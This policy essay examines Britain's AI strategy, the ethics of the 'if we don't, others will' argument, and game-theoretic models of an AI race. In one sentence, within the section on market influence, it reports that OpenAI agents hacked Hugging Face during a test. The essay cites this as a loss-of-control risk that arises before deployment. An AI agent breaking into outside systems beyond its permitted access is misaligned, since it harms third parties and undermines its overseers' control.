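A supporter of the government could reasonably count it as a success that the White House lifted the ban in October after Narayan's lobbying. Britain had something the Americans wanted to keep working with, or at least a minister they would listen to, and most countries have neither. AISI also published its unflattering findings about Astra during this period, so it evidently didn't withhold criticism to protect its access.

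But Kendall had set a higher standard in April, when she said that a country with true leverage is an "indispensable partner". If AISI were indispensable, the White House would have hesitated to shut it out. Britain got its access back because another government changed its mind, and that government could change it again.

Parliament could make testing a legal condition of selling a frontier model in Britain, so that AISI would no longer depend on the companies' goodwill. Labour's manifesto promised binding regulation of the companies that build the most powerful models. By December 2025 the government had not introduced a bill, and LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) suggested that AISI could become the regulator under such a bill. However, some companies that disliked the terms might keep their models out of Britain.

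### Half a billion pounds

Narayan's answer to this sort of dependence is to build up AI in Britain. The government does this mainly through Sovereign AI, a £500 million fund that invests in British AI companies. Its first two direct investments were in Callosum, which works on AI infrastructure, and Ineffable Intelligence, founded by David Silver, one of the leading scientists behind DeepMind. Companies in the scheme can also get free time on the country's largest supercomputers and visa decisions within one working day. The fund will pay the legal fees of a start-up that wants to become a British company, according to *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*.

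American companies are spending far more. In 2026, Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending that year. Much of this goes on data centres. At that rate, the four companies would spend the equivalent of the fund's entire £500 million budget (roughly $670 million) about every eight hours.

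The comparison is a bit unfair, because the fund buys stakes in young companies, which is much cheaper than building data centres. But the fund is small even beside private investment in Britain, where AI start-ups raised £6 billion in 2025. The Spectator's *Does Rachel Reeves know anything about AI?* (2026) asked why public money was needed when private capital was already pouring into AI. The best reply is that the free computing, the visas and the government contracts may matter more to a start-up than the cash.

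A British frontier model is not the obvious goal either. Computer Weekly's *Reeves speaks up about UK sovereign AI* reports the consultancy Forrester's view that it is often unrealistic and unnecessary for a country to develop its own. The article adds that high electricity prices for data centres are holding back Britain's plans.

Ministers would rather find a part of the supply chain that the rest of the world can't do without. Their favourite precedent is Arm, the chip designer from Cambridge. Narayan traces it to two public decisions. In 1978 a Labour government put £50 million into Inmos, a semiconductor company. In 1981 the BBC gave Acorn Computers the contract for its educational computer, the BBC Micro. Inmos didn't survive, but a handful of its workers joined Acorn, and Acorn helped to create Arm, now worth more than $100 billion. Small public investments can have very large effects,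 but they can also have none, and speeches leave out the ones that led nowhere.

Arm is a good example for the argument about growth but a poor one for the argument about influence. Kendall points out that its processor designs are in almost every smartphone. By her "keystone" theory, that should have given Britain a great deal of leverage in the smartphone era, yet Narayan says Britain sat out that revolution and became dependent on others. One reason is that the leverage belongs to the company, whose majority owner is SoftBank, a Japanese firm. Another is that leverage requires a credible threat to stop supply. The White House could hold back American models from its allies for a few weeks, but a British minister could hardly cut off the world's supply of phones.

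DeepMind raises a similar problem, since it started in London but belongs to Google. If Britain is to gain influence by building AI, it also has to keep ownership of the AI companies it builds.

### Influence through the market

The European Union has instead tried to shape AI by setting conditions on access to its customers. No European company leads the frontier, but the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts duties on anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever they trained it. The European Commission can investigate and fine those providers. Powell and Jung argue that when European governments act together, the technology giants' threats to leave are not credible because the market is too large to abandon.

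This is a serious counterexample to Narayan's view that ownership has to come before influence, because it shows that a bloc can acquire legal power over frontier companies without owning any. It is less clear whether the bloc will use that power. In November 2025 the EU proposed to ease parts of the AI Act in its "Digital Omnibus", and Powell and Jung complain that European governments have repeatedly failed to use the competition powers they already have. AISI has no such powers, but companies have changed particular safeguards because of its work.

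Britain alone is a smaller market, so a company's threat to leave it is easier to believe, but it still has some of this influence. When Elon Musk's chatbot Grok was producing sexualised deepfakes of women and children, Kendall demanded that he disable the feature and pointed out that such images break British law, neither of which required Britain to have its own chatbot.

Governments can also influence AI through what they buy. A health service that spends large sums on software can insist on certain tests or features, but this gives it more say over applications than over the frontier models underneath them. The developer of a general-purpose model has customers worldwide and is unlikely to retrain it to suit one of them.

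So testing, selling and buying each give Britain some influence, mostly over products and safeguards. That helps against misuse and other everyday harms, but less against loss of control, because a model can be dangerous before anyone sells it. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July did so during a test. Rules about which products may be sold in London or Paris, or conditions in a hospital's contract, would have come too late to prevent that. A country would need influence over how companies train and test their models. AISI comes closest to having that influence, but only because the companies choose to give it access.

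Narayan has a point that influence without ownership is precarious. But £500 million in start-up stakes doesn't give Britain ownership of anything at the frontier, and won't unless one of the start-ups grows enormously.

### Whose values?

Even if Britain does influence AI, its influence might not be good. Ministers say British involvement would make AI reflect "our values", but they are rather vague about what those values are. Kendall and Reeves talk mostly about sharing the benefits widely. In October, Narayan urged companies not to release systems whose risks they can't adequately control, as Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats* reported. These are good aims, but Canadian or German ministers would presumably share them.

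British respondents in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment wanted AI rules to put safety first, and wanted government to write them. If those are British values, the government's record is mixed. It pays for the best-funded testing body in the world, but after years it still hasn't introduced the binding regulation it promised. At Bloomberg, Kendall said one reason to come to Britain is that it doesn't burden business with unnecessary red tape.

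The companies could also influence the government. The government depends on frontier companies for access to models, investment in data centres and the tools it wants everyone to adopt. Regulatory capture happens when officials who are supposed to control an industry end up serving it, usually because they depend on it in this way or because people move between government and industry.

Powell and Jung list several worrying signs at Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority. The government replaced its chair with a former Amazon executive and told it to prioritise investment. The chair of the regulator's inquiry into cloud computing resigned over the slow pace of change. In September 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, wrote to the government after its research agency ARIA lost its chair, Mr Clifford. Byrne asked whether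 ministers would review the rules on moving between senior public roles and big technology companies.

This isn't proof of capture, because a competition regulator also needs people who understand the companies it regulates, and most of those people have worked for one. But a government in this position should be keen on outside scrutiny, and AISI has done poorly on this. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that AISI left its request for a meeting unconfirmed for almost two months, then offered a date when MPs would be away.

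### What it costs to take part, and what it costs not to

Reeves's strongest number in *Chancellor Rachel Reeves speech at the AI Adoption Summit* is an estimate from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points to British productivity growth over the next decade. Even the low end would be welcome in a country whose productivity has barely grown since 2008. But a business doesn't need a British model to become more productive, so the estimate supports adopting AI much more than it supports building it in Britain.

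Ministers point to the past to show the harm of standing aside. Narayan says that nobody of working age in Britain has seen a start-up grow into one of the ten largest companies on the London stock market, whereas eight of the ten largest in the United States began as start-ups within that time. Britain is surely poorer as a result.

But Narayan says Britain missed out because of low investment and a culture that resents successful people. Caution about the dangers of computers wasn't the cause, so the history shows what a country loses by investing too little, rather than what it would lose by slowing down a dangerous technology on purpose.

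It is also hard to reconcile with Kendall's history. She says that countries prosper more by adopting new technologies widely than by inventing them. British people took to the internet and the smartphone about as eagerly as anyone, so by her theory the country should have done well. Narayan says it did badly because it didn't own the companies. Perhaps both are partly right, and British consumers adopted the technology while too many businesses didn't. Either way, Kendall's history supports spending the money on training and helping firms use AI, while Narayan's supports giving it to founders.

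Taking part might also add to the race. When Kendall says that Britain must accelerate because other countries are accelerating, she gives those countries one more reason to do the same. Britain's contribution is small, and most of what the government pays for (adoption schemes, skills courses, chips) has little to do with the most dangerous research. An investment like the one in Ineffable Intelligence is a more serious concern, because if the company succeeds beyond everyone's hopes, it will be one more competitor at the frontier.

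A small contribution can matter when the stakes are this high. Suppose that British investment raised the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With about eight billion people alive, that is 8,000 expected deaths, which is a lot to weigh against faster growth. If AISI's work lowered the chance by two in a million, investment and AISI together would be well worth having. Nobody can measure either effect that precisely, or even be sure that they are of similar size. But someone worried about extinction would want to see the two effects compared, and in their speeches the ministers compare only how each choice would affect growth.

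Britain could also have one effect without the other by keeping AISI and dropping the investments in companies that might one day reach the frontier. Ministers usually defend the whole package together, so AISI's good record in testing ends up supporting the fund as well.

### "Acceleration is not a strategy"

Powell and Jung agree that governments have to keep up with AI and that growing the sector is part of the answer, but they argue that British ministers have confused growing the industry with shaping it. Governments give three reasons for wanting "sovereign" AI: growth, security and leverage. A bigger AI sector helps fairly directly with growth and security. Leverage is useful only if a government uses it for something, and Powell and Jung find little sign of a plan for doing so.

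There is some evidence that the market won't supply the direction by itself. In earlier IPPR research, 85 per cent of AI applications aimed at general improvements to business processes, and only 15 per cent at specific problems in particular sectors. In health, most AI firms work on clinical uses and few on preventing illness, even though prevention matters so much to people's health. The government has its own projects, but many of the ones it showcases are small, such as a tool that converts text into British spelling.

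Their alternative is for the state to decide what it wants AI to do, then use procurement, regulation and public investment to get it. A hospital system might pay for fewer admissions rather than for software licences. The government could set rules of conduct for dominant companies under a law Parliament passed in 2024. Where a country can't realistically compete at the frontier, they suggest it could be a "fast follower", which waits to see which innovations are valuable and then finds a cheaper way to reproduce them.

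Narayan's answer is that a country can't steer AI if it is far behind in developing it. If a government makes demands before it has any AI companies, founders and investors may go elsewhere, leaving it with nothing to direct. This argument has some force for frontier models but very little for competition law, where the government already has the powers it needs and can use them without waiting for a leading British AI company. Fast following would save money and might well capture most of the economic gain, but a country that waits for others to invent the technology can't expect much influence over it.

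Still, ministers could accept nearly everything Powell and Jung propose and keep their overall argument. Theirs is a dispute about how to take part.

### What PauseAI is asking for

The campaign group PauseAI disagrees more deeply, and first objects that Kendall misdescribed its position. "No serious advocate is calling for Britain to shut down its AI industry unilaterally," said Joseph Miller, its British director, in PauseAI's *UK Technology Secretary overlooks risks posed by AI*. The group wants an international agreement to pause work on frontier systems until there is a clear consensus that people can build and govern them safely. The pause would not cover narrow systems, such as those that help doctors with diagnoses.

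If that is the proposal, Kendall's objection does not apply, because other nations could exploit a unilateral slowdown but not a coordinated one they had joined. Her closing choice, between shaping AI and being left at its mercy, leaves out the possibility that nations could shape AI by agreeing to slow it down.

Kendall's criticism would fit the LabourList article better. Its author also wants an international prohibition on superintelligence, with Britain leading the negotiations, but thinks Parliament should make pursuing it illegal at home too. That domestic ban would bind Britain whatever other countries did. It might do less harm than she fears, because few companies in Britain are close to building superintelligence and the rest of the industry could continue. But Google DeepMind is in London, and it could move the relevant work to California.

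The government's best reply to PauseAI is that an agreement needs the United States, and the United States doesn't want one. In September, Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". Until that changes, Britain can at least test models, defend its hospitals against cyber attacks and build the expertise it would need to negotiate an agreement or check that others were complying with it. A country that had stayed out of AI altogether would have less to offer in those talks.

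This is a good reason to keep AISI but not much of a reason to reject a coordinated slowdown, because Britain could do all of those things while asking for one. The government has already moved some way in that direction. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that Andy Burnham told world leaders in September that Britain could be an "honest broker" and draw up a single set of global principles and standards for frontier AI. In October, reporters asked Narayan whether domestic safeguards were futile unless the United States agreed to similar ones. LBC quoted him as saying that Britain had to work internationally but would go further than its allies where necessary to keep the public safe.

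## "If we don't, others will" as a moral argument

Ministers who say that other countries will build AI anyway are using an old argument. Arms exporters have relied on it for decades, and philosophers have been picking it apart since the 1970s. This "others will" argument holds that refraining is pointless or harmful because someone else will do the same thing, perhaps worse. It sounds like a single thought, but it makes three claims:

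1. If we refrain, others will do it (a prediction).
2. So our refraining changes nothing, or makes things worse (a claim about difference).
3. So we may do it, or even must (a moral conclusion).

The prediction that others will may be wrong. In 2014 Hong Kong's police used British tear gas on peaceful pro-democracy protesters, and Philip Hammond, then foreign secretary, thought it hardly mattered where the gas came from. "They could buy CS gas from the US," he said. Christensen's *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* uses the remark to illustrate what it calls the inconsequence argument. But Hammond said only that the police could buy the gas from the US. The American government might have refused to license the sale, as the British government stopped licensing new sales in 2019.

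Even if the Americans would have sold the gas, it might have cost more or arrived later, leaving the police with less of it. In that case, Britain's sale did make a difference. But even if the American gas would have been just as cheap and prompt, it doesn't follow that Britain was right to sell its own. Someone is always willing to work as a hired killer or a police torturer, and hardly anyone thinks this excuses the person who takes the job.

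The moral conclusion can also be weaker or stronger. If holding back would change nothing, it follows at most that we may go ahead. To show that we must go ahead, someone has to show that holding back would make things worse. Hammond needed only the weaker conclusion, but Liz Kendall needed the stronger one to condemn calls for a pause in AI.

### If only outcomes count

The argument that "if we don't, others will" is hardest for consequentialists to resist, because they believe that whether an act is right depends only on its outcomes. Glover (1975) examines it from a consequentialist standpoint in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, which begins with a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. He agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't.

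Glover replies that the scientist has counted only what happens in the laboratory. If he refused, he could look for more useful research, which his replacement might never have done. A refusal on principle might also make his colleagues think a little worse of weapons work, and he could campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he instead took the job and secretly worked as slowly as he could get away with, he would have to deceive people every day, and the habit might spread to the rest of his life.

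These side effects often make refusing the job the better choice, but not always. Glover admits that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do more good by taking it.

Bernard Williams had already described someone like that in *A critique of utilitarianism* (Williams, 1973). George has a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health and small children, and his wife's job is straining the family. In the University of Notre Dame's retelling, *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”*, an older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George objects to chemical warfare, but if he refuses, the post will go to a man who would pursue the research with more zeal. Utilitarians, who judge outcomes by how well off people are, would tell George to accept, according to Florida International University's *Lecture Supplement on Bernard Williams’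 “Against Utilitarianism”*.

George's case is so hard because it involves displacement, meaning that if he does the job, someone else can't. The laboratory has only one vacancy, so the zealous man can't work there while George does.

A common reply is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover doesn't think this question helps, because the answer depends on how we describe the act. If every scientist worked on chemical weapons, the result would be terrible, but if every scientist did so only when an equally able one would otherwise take the job, the result would be the same as if they all refused. Ignoring how others will react can also be dangerous. Glover's example is a state in a balance of terror that disarms because it would be good if all states did, and that may be destroyed if no other state disarms.

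Derek Parfit answers that it can be a mistake to judge acts one at a time. In *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984), he imagines that X tricks him into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Before the poison works, Y kills him painlessly. Y hasn't made things worse for him, since he was about to die anyway. X hasn't either, since Y would have killed him without the poison. Yet if both had acted differently, he would have lived. Parfit concludes that X and Y act wrongly because they harm him together, even though neither does so alone.

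Two companies racing to build the same dangerous system may be in a similar position. If each would build it even if the other stopped, neither can prevent the harm by stopping alone, but they could prevent it by both stopping.

Parfit then changes the story so that Y can save someone else's life, but only in a way that also kills the poisoned man at once. This time Parfit thinks Y does what he ought to do. A company that builds dangerous AI to keep a worse developer from getting there first would like its case to be like Y's. But the man has already drunk the poison, so Y can't affect whether X gives it to him. A rival developer that is still deciding what to build, and how fast, can react to what the company does.

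Parfit also thinks that someone can choose the best act available, given what everyone else is doing, and still fail to do what they should. That person should have asked whether they belonged to a group that could have done better together, and whether they could have persuaded the group to do so. By this standard, a government that is sure its rival won't stop alone still has to find out whether the two could stop together.

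### What an arms seller would have to know

An arms seller who argues that others would make the sale anyway has to show more than that another supplier is willing. Christensen says the seller would also have to find out how many weapons the buyer wants and when, whether other suppliers can deliver that many in time, whether their governments might refuse or revoke the licences, and what they charge. Price matters because a cheaper British offer leaves the buyer with money for more weapons. The British government has often been unable to answer such questions, because some of its export licences, including one issued for Hong Kong in 2015, set no limit on quantity and it kept no record of the value of the sales.

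Christensen argues that sellers should presume that their sales make a difference until they have evidence otherwise. Customers usually pick a supplier for a reason, such as price or quality. Similarly, a company that chooses Britain for an AI data centre probably couldn't get quite the same electricity, staff or planning permission elsewhere. A minister who tells investors that Britain has something special to offer can't easily also tell critics that the same work would go ahead without Britain.

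The paper also distinguishes conditional exporters, who sell only if they expect the sale to make no difference, from unconditional ones, who would sell anyway. Both can use the "others will" argument, but only conditional exporters would change what they do if it turned out to be false. This distinction is a useful test for governments and AI companies. Those that go ahead only because others will should be able to say what evidence would make them stop, and should be looking for it.

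Christensen's main objection applies even when the buyer would have got the same weapons from someone else. The victims may reasonably see the sale as a sign that the seller doesn't care what happens to them, and this insult adds to the harm the weapons do. A consequentialist should count it, because it makes people's lives worse. People might feel similarly insulted if their government admitted that AI could kill them and then helped to build it. That insult would be a real harm, but the government could reduce it by explaining itself, and it is small compared with the deaths AI could cause.

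### Harm 100 against harm 120

Suppose an action would cause 100 units of harm if we took it and 120 if a rival took it instead. Suppose also that if we take it, the rival won't take it at all.

If we refrain and there is a 90 per cent chance that the rival acts, the expected harm is 0.9 × 120, or 108. Going ahead causes 100, so it is better. But if the chance is 70 per cent, the expected harm of refraining is 84, and refraining is better. The break-even point is 100 ÷ 120, or about 83 per cent, so the fact that a rival will probably act isn't enough to justify going ahead.

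The break-even point depends on how much worse the rival is. Suppose we would cause 100 units of harm. If the rival would cause 200, going ahead is better whenever the chance that it will build if we don't is above 50 per cent. If the rival would cause 105, that chance has to be above 95 per cent. If the rival is no worse than we are, going ahead is never better than holding back. So people who want to go ahead have a motive to exaggerate how bad their rivals are. Two companies may each believe that its own product would cause 100 units of harm and the other's would cause 120. They can't both be right, but both may build because they believe it.

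Here, rounding 90 per cent up to certainty would overstate the expected harm of refraining by 12 units. Parfit calls it a mistake to ignore small chances when the stakes are high. He says a single vote in an American presidential election might have a one in a hundred million chance of deciding the result, but can still be worth casting because the result affects so many people. Similarly, nuclear engineers should not ignore a one-in-a-million chance that a component will fail and cause a catastrophe. A small chance that a rival would hold back from dangerous AI if we did also matters, as does a small chance that our going ahead would prevent something worse.

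### When both go ahead

The calculations so far depend on one developer's entry keeping another out, as George would keep out another chemist by taking the laboratory job. Frontier AI isn't much like that, because more than one developer can build it, and several companies already are.

Suppose the chance that the rival acts is 90 per cent whatever we do. The expected harm of refraining is still 108. If we go ahead, the world faces our 100 as well as the possible harm from the rival. If the two harms add up, the expected total is 208. If they overlap, so that the world suffers only the worse of the two, the expected harm is 118. They might overlap if both sides risked the same catastrophe. Refraining has the lower expected harm in both cases.

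Displacement can also be partial. The table shows the expected harm of going ahead, to compare with 108 for refraining.

| Chance that the rival also acts if we go ahead | Harms add up | Only the worse harm counts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (complete displacement) | 100 | 100 |
| 5% | 106 | 101 |
| 40% | 148 | 108 |
| 90% (no displacement) | 208 | 118 |

If the harms add up, going ahead has to cut the chance that the rival acts from 90 per cent to less than 7, a drop of 83 percentage points, which is the same as the original break-even figure. If the harms overlap completely, it has to cut the chance to less than 40 per cent. Either way, being almost sure that the rival will act doesn't help the case for going ahead unless we are also fairly sure that going ahead would stop it.

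We might still do some good by going ahead alongside the rival. If we invented a cheap safeguard and the rival copied it, the rival's version might cause 60 units of harm instead of 120. That could be an excellent reason to take part, but it depends on our having influence, which doesn't follow from the claim that others will go ahead.

If we go ahead, we might also make the rival hurry. Suppose it skips some safety tests to keep up with us, and the harm it would cause rises from 120 to 150. With no displacement, the expected harm of going ahead rises to 145 if only the worse harm counts, and to 235 if the harms add up.

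Glover calls this kind of feedback a spiral. In a run on a currency, for example, people trust the currency less when they see fewer others buying it, so even fewer buy. He warns that we can seldom tell where a spiral will start or how quickly it will accelerate.

Racing also affects our prediction of what the rival will do. If we have only seen the rival while racing against it, we may know that it is 90 per cent likely to go ahead when we do, but the calculation depends on how likely it is to go ahead when we don't. If that chance is 70 per cent, we are on the other side of the break-even point, and using the 90 per cent figure would lead us to the wrong conclusion. We could also make the opposite mistake, because a rival that saw us stop might speed up to take the lead. Which mistake is more likely depends on what each side stands to gain by winning, and game theorists have built models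 of this.

### Clean hands

Williams had deeper objections to consequentialism. According to Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021), a set of teaching notes, he thought it made people responsible for too much, including what other people do. Under consequentialism, George would be responsible for the zealous chemist's research if he turned down the job, because he could have prevented it. Williams also thought that people who reason like this can't keep their integrity. George's opposition to chemical warfare is part of who he is, and a consequentialist would have him put it aside because of how someone else would behave.

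Glover names a similar idea after Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, the Soviet dissident, who said in his Nobel lecture that a brave person can refuse to take part in lies, even though they may enter the world and even rule it without his help. In the same way, a person can judge a result by how bad it is and still refuse to bring it about.

The obvious reply is that refusing to do wrong can lead to more deaths. In another of Williams's stories, a traveller called Jim comes across soldiers who are about to shoot 20 captives. They offer to free 19 if Jim shoots one himself, but if he refuses, all 20 die. Glover complains that such a refusal keeps Jim's hands clean while other people suffer the consequences. The same could be true of our example, where a 90 per cent chance that the rival acts makes refraining 8 units worse than going ahead. If each unit is a life, we could expect eight more people to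 die because we refused to take part.

Someone who cares about agency can give extra weight to harm they do themselves without treating agency as absolute. If we count our own harm as 10 per cent worse than harm done by others, our 100 becomes 110, and the break-even point rises from 83 to about 92 per cent. If we count it as 20 per cent worse, going ahead is never better, even when the rival is certain to act. Jim would have to count his own killing as 20 times as bad as a soldier's before refusing came out ahead. So a modest concern about our own agency can rule out going ahead when the rival is slightly worse than we are, but not when it is 20 times worse.

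Williams said only that it wasn't obvious Jim should shoot. Glover suspects people are drawn to refusal partly because they confuse judging an act with judging a person. We can admire someone who couldn't bring himself to fire and still think he should have.

The two views sometimes agree. Solzhenitsyn's own defiance did so much good in Russia that a consequentialist could approve of it. Even in freer countries, Glover writes, such acts "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". A well-known AI researcher who resigned on principle might have a similar effect. Most people who resign don't have that much influence, as Glover admits when he contrasts the ordinary scientist with Bertrand Russell.

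### Complicity

People can also be at fault for helping with a wrong that someone else commits. A getaway driver is still an accomplice even if the robbers had another driver ready and would have gone ahead without him. This matters for governments and investors that don't build AI but supply money, land or electricity to those who do.

Christensen argues that an arms seller who uses the inconsequence argument may be exploiting the victims. Their own government endangers them, other suppliers are ready to arm it, and the seller treats this misfortune as a chance to make money. A funeral director also makes money from misfortune, but by easing people's grief, whereas an arms seller makes the danger possible.

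AISI is more like the funeral director, since its work exists only because AI is dangerous, and it aims to reduce that danger. An investor who backs a reckless developer on the grounds that the developer will find the money somewhere anyway is closer to the arms seller.

Christensen tests how far this goes with Victor Tadros's version of Jim's story. A soldier is about to kill one villager. If Jim does it for him, the soldier will give Jim some jellybeans that would otherwise go to waste. Tadros thinks it would surely be wrong for Jim to kill the villager, even though the villager would be no worse off. Christensen points out that Jim has to kill to get his jellybeans, while many arms exporters only want to be paid and would get their money even if rebels blew up the weapons on delivery. AI developers are even less like Jim, because a catastrophe would ruin their plans along with everyone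 else's. If they are wrong to take the risk, they are guilty of recklessness rather than murder.

To be complicit, a supplier must also be contributing to something wrong. Someone who sells tear gas to a repressive police force has a fair idea of how the police will use it, whereas a company that sells electricity to an AI developer may be helping it to train a dangerous model or to translate letters. The charge of complicity is strongest against a supplier who knows that the work is dangerous and helps with the dangerous part.

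Parfit's test for who belongs to a harmful group may excuse some suppliers. He says the group that harms people together is the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. If X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, the poisoned man would have lived, but Astaire isn't one of the killers, because X and Y could have prevented the death by themselves. Similarly, if the frontier companies could prevent a catastrophe by all stopping, and would cause it with or without British money, Britain may not belong to the group that causes it. But this wouldn't excuse Britain if its money increased the danger.

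### A company, a frontier state and a middle power

A safety-minded company may build frontier AI partly because it thinks others would build it less carefully, but it can't count on displacing much of their work. A rival that loses a customer to it loses revenue but can usually carry on. The company's best argument for building is that it can invent safeguards that others copy and show governments what careful development looks like. Its worst effect may be to make rivals hurry. But if it quit, its researchers might go to work for those rivals.

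An employee of that company is closer to George's position. If she turns down a post in a safety team, someone else will fill it, perhaps someone who cares less about safety. So the "others will" argument is more convincing from her than from her employer. But there is a case against taking the job if the company makes its rivals hurry and she would help it grow, or if she could make better use of her time.

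By contrast, a frontier state such as the United States could slow the whole frontier by holding back, at least for a while. The American case for going ahead therefore depends on showing that holding back would make things worse, which requires evidence about what China would do and how harmful a Chinese lead would be. Losing the lead might be very bad for the United States but only slightly bad for the world. A government may put its own citizens first to some extent, but the moral argument has to count harm to everyone.

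Building a dangerous system first would stop a rival from building one only if the first developer could use its lead to hold the rival back, or if the rival gave up. Otherwise the world would end up with two such systems.

For a middle power such as Britain, the strength of the "others will" argument depends on the decision. If Britain refuses a data centre, the company can probably build it elsewhere, so refusing changes little and the argument has some force. The argument is weaker as a reason to fund a new frontier developer. Others will build frontier AI anyway, but no American company will shut down in response to the funding, so Britain would be adding to the number of developers.

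Britain's contribution would be small, but Glover uses a thought experiment to argue that small contributions still count. A hundred bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch. A week later they return, now with moral qualms about stealing. Each bowl holds 100 beans, and this time each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit decides he has harmed no one, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. A middle power that adds a little to a dangerous race should likewise count its share of the harm, though one that only replaces another host may have added nothing.

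The argument for testing is different again, because Britain should keep doing it on the grounds that others may not. If Britain closed AISI, there is little reason to think another government would soon replace the work, given how much less the Americans spend on theirs.

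## When slowing down is rational if rivals may not

Whether a government should race to build AI depends partly on what its rival would do if the government held back, and the rival faces the same question. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It can show what even a government that cares only about its own interests has to believe for racing to be the better choice, though it can't predict what China will do.

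### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

The best-known model is the prisoner's dilemma, which originated at RAND, an American research organisation, in the 1950s (RAND, *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, 2025). The police arrest two partners in crime and question them separately. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If both talk, each serves five. If only one talks, he goes free and his partner serves ten. Each prisoner serves less time by talking, whatever his partner does. He serves no time instead of one year if his partner stays silent, and five years instead of ten if his partner talks. So both talk and serve five years, although each would have served only one if both had stayed silent.

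*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) puts the usual case for racing in the same form. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of thinking. In each cell below, the first number shows how well we do and the second how well our rival does. Only the ranking of the numbers matters.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival pauses | Rival races |
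|---|---|---|
| We pause | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| We race | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Racing gets us 4 instead of 3 if the rival pauses, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. The rival is in the same position, so we both race and get 2 each, when we could have had 3 each if we had both paused.

In a trust dilemma, each side prefers that both hold back, but will hold back only if it expects the other to. Game theorists also call this a stag hunt, after a story about two hunters. They can catch a stag together or a hare each alone, but a hunter who waits for the stag by himself goes hungry.

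| Trust dilemma | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We pause | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| We race | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side now does better by pausing if its rival pauses (5 against 3) and by racing if its rival races (1 against 0). Mutual pausing and mutual racing are therefore both equilibria, meaning neither side can gain by changing its choice alone.

People who say "if we don't, others will" usually assume they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Their prediction would then be safe, because a sensible rival would race whatever we did, but they wouldn't need it, because we would do better by racing even if the rival paused. In a trust dilemma, the argument for racing depends on the prediction. If we are sure the rival will race, we should still race. But the rival will race only if it expects us to, so we can't treat its decision as independent of ours.

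The choice of dilemma also affects what people think of treaties. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner calling the hope of an international safety treaty "fanciful". Aschenbrenner's 2024 predictions about AI have reportedly been influential in Washington. His doubt would be reasonable in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by breaking the treaty than by keeping it. In a trust dilemma, a state that expected the other to keep the treaty would want to keep it too.

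### How bad a catastrophe would have to be

Two states can face different dilemmas depending on how they rate the possible outcomes. In an invented example, two equally capable states both want to build superintelligence first. For each state, winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −C. Each state that races adds an independent 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, while a state that pauses adds none. If only one state races, it wins. If both race or both pause, each has an even chance of winning.

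Suppose the rival pauses. If we pause too, our expected payoff is 0.5. If we race, we win unless there is a catastrophe, so our expected payoff is 0.85 − 0.15C. Racing is better only if C is below about 2.33 (0.35 ÷ 0.15).

Suppose the rival races. If we pause, we lose and still face the rival's 15 per cent risk, so our expected payoff is −0.15C. If we race as well, the chance that neither of us causes a catastrophe is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72 per cent. We win half the time when there is no catastrophe, so our expected payoff is about 0.36 − 0.28C. Racing is better only if C is below about 2.83.

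The table shows what we can expect for three values of C.

| | C = 1 | C = 2.5 | C = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| We race, rival pauses | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| We pause, rival races | −0.15 | −0.38 | −0.60 |
| Both race | 0.08 | −0.33 | −0.75 |
| Result | Both race | Depends on trust | Both pause |

Below 2.33 this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both states race. Above 2.83 both pause, and a state should pause even if certain that its rival won't. Racing too would give it an even chance of winning if nothing went wrong, but would nearly double the risk of catastrophe, from 15 to 28 per cent.

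Between the two thresholds, the states are in a trust dilemma. If C is 2.5, a state should pause only if it thinks there is at least a 63 per cent chance that its rival will pause. If C is 2.7, a 24 per cent chance is enough. So the two states need less trust to pause together when the catastrophe would be worse.

The thresholds also depend on how much better winning is than losing. If losing is worth 0.3 instead of 0, perhaps because the winner would share its medicines and sell its software, the thresholds fall to about 1.33 and 1.68.

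If the rival is pausing, racing replaces our even chance of losing with a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. Racing is then better only if losing is more than 30 per cent as bad as a catastrophe, where each is measured by how much worse it is than winning. If the rival is racing, the threshold is about 26 per cent. Neither threshold depends on the value we assign to losing.

Most people would probably say that coming second to another country is nowhere near 30 per cent as bad as human extinction. Someone who thinks the loser would live under a foreign dictatorship for ever might disagree. How bad losing must be to justify racing also depends on the risk. If each racer added only a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, racing would make sense whenever losing was more than about 10 per cent as bad as a catastrophe. If each added 30 per cent, losing would have to be 60 per cent as bad to justify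 racing against a rival that paused. So two people can agree about China and still disagree about racing, because one of them thinks AI is more dangerous.

### Why racers cut corners

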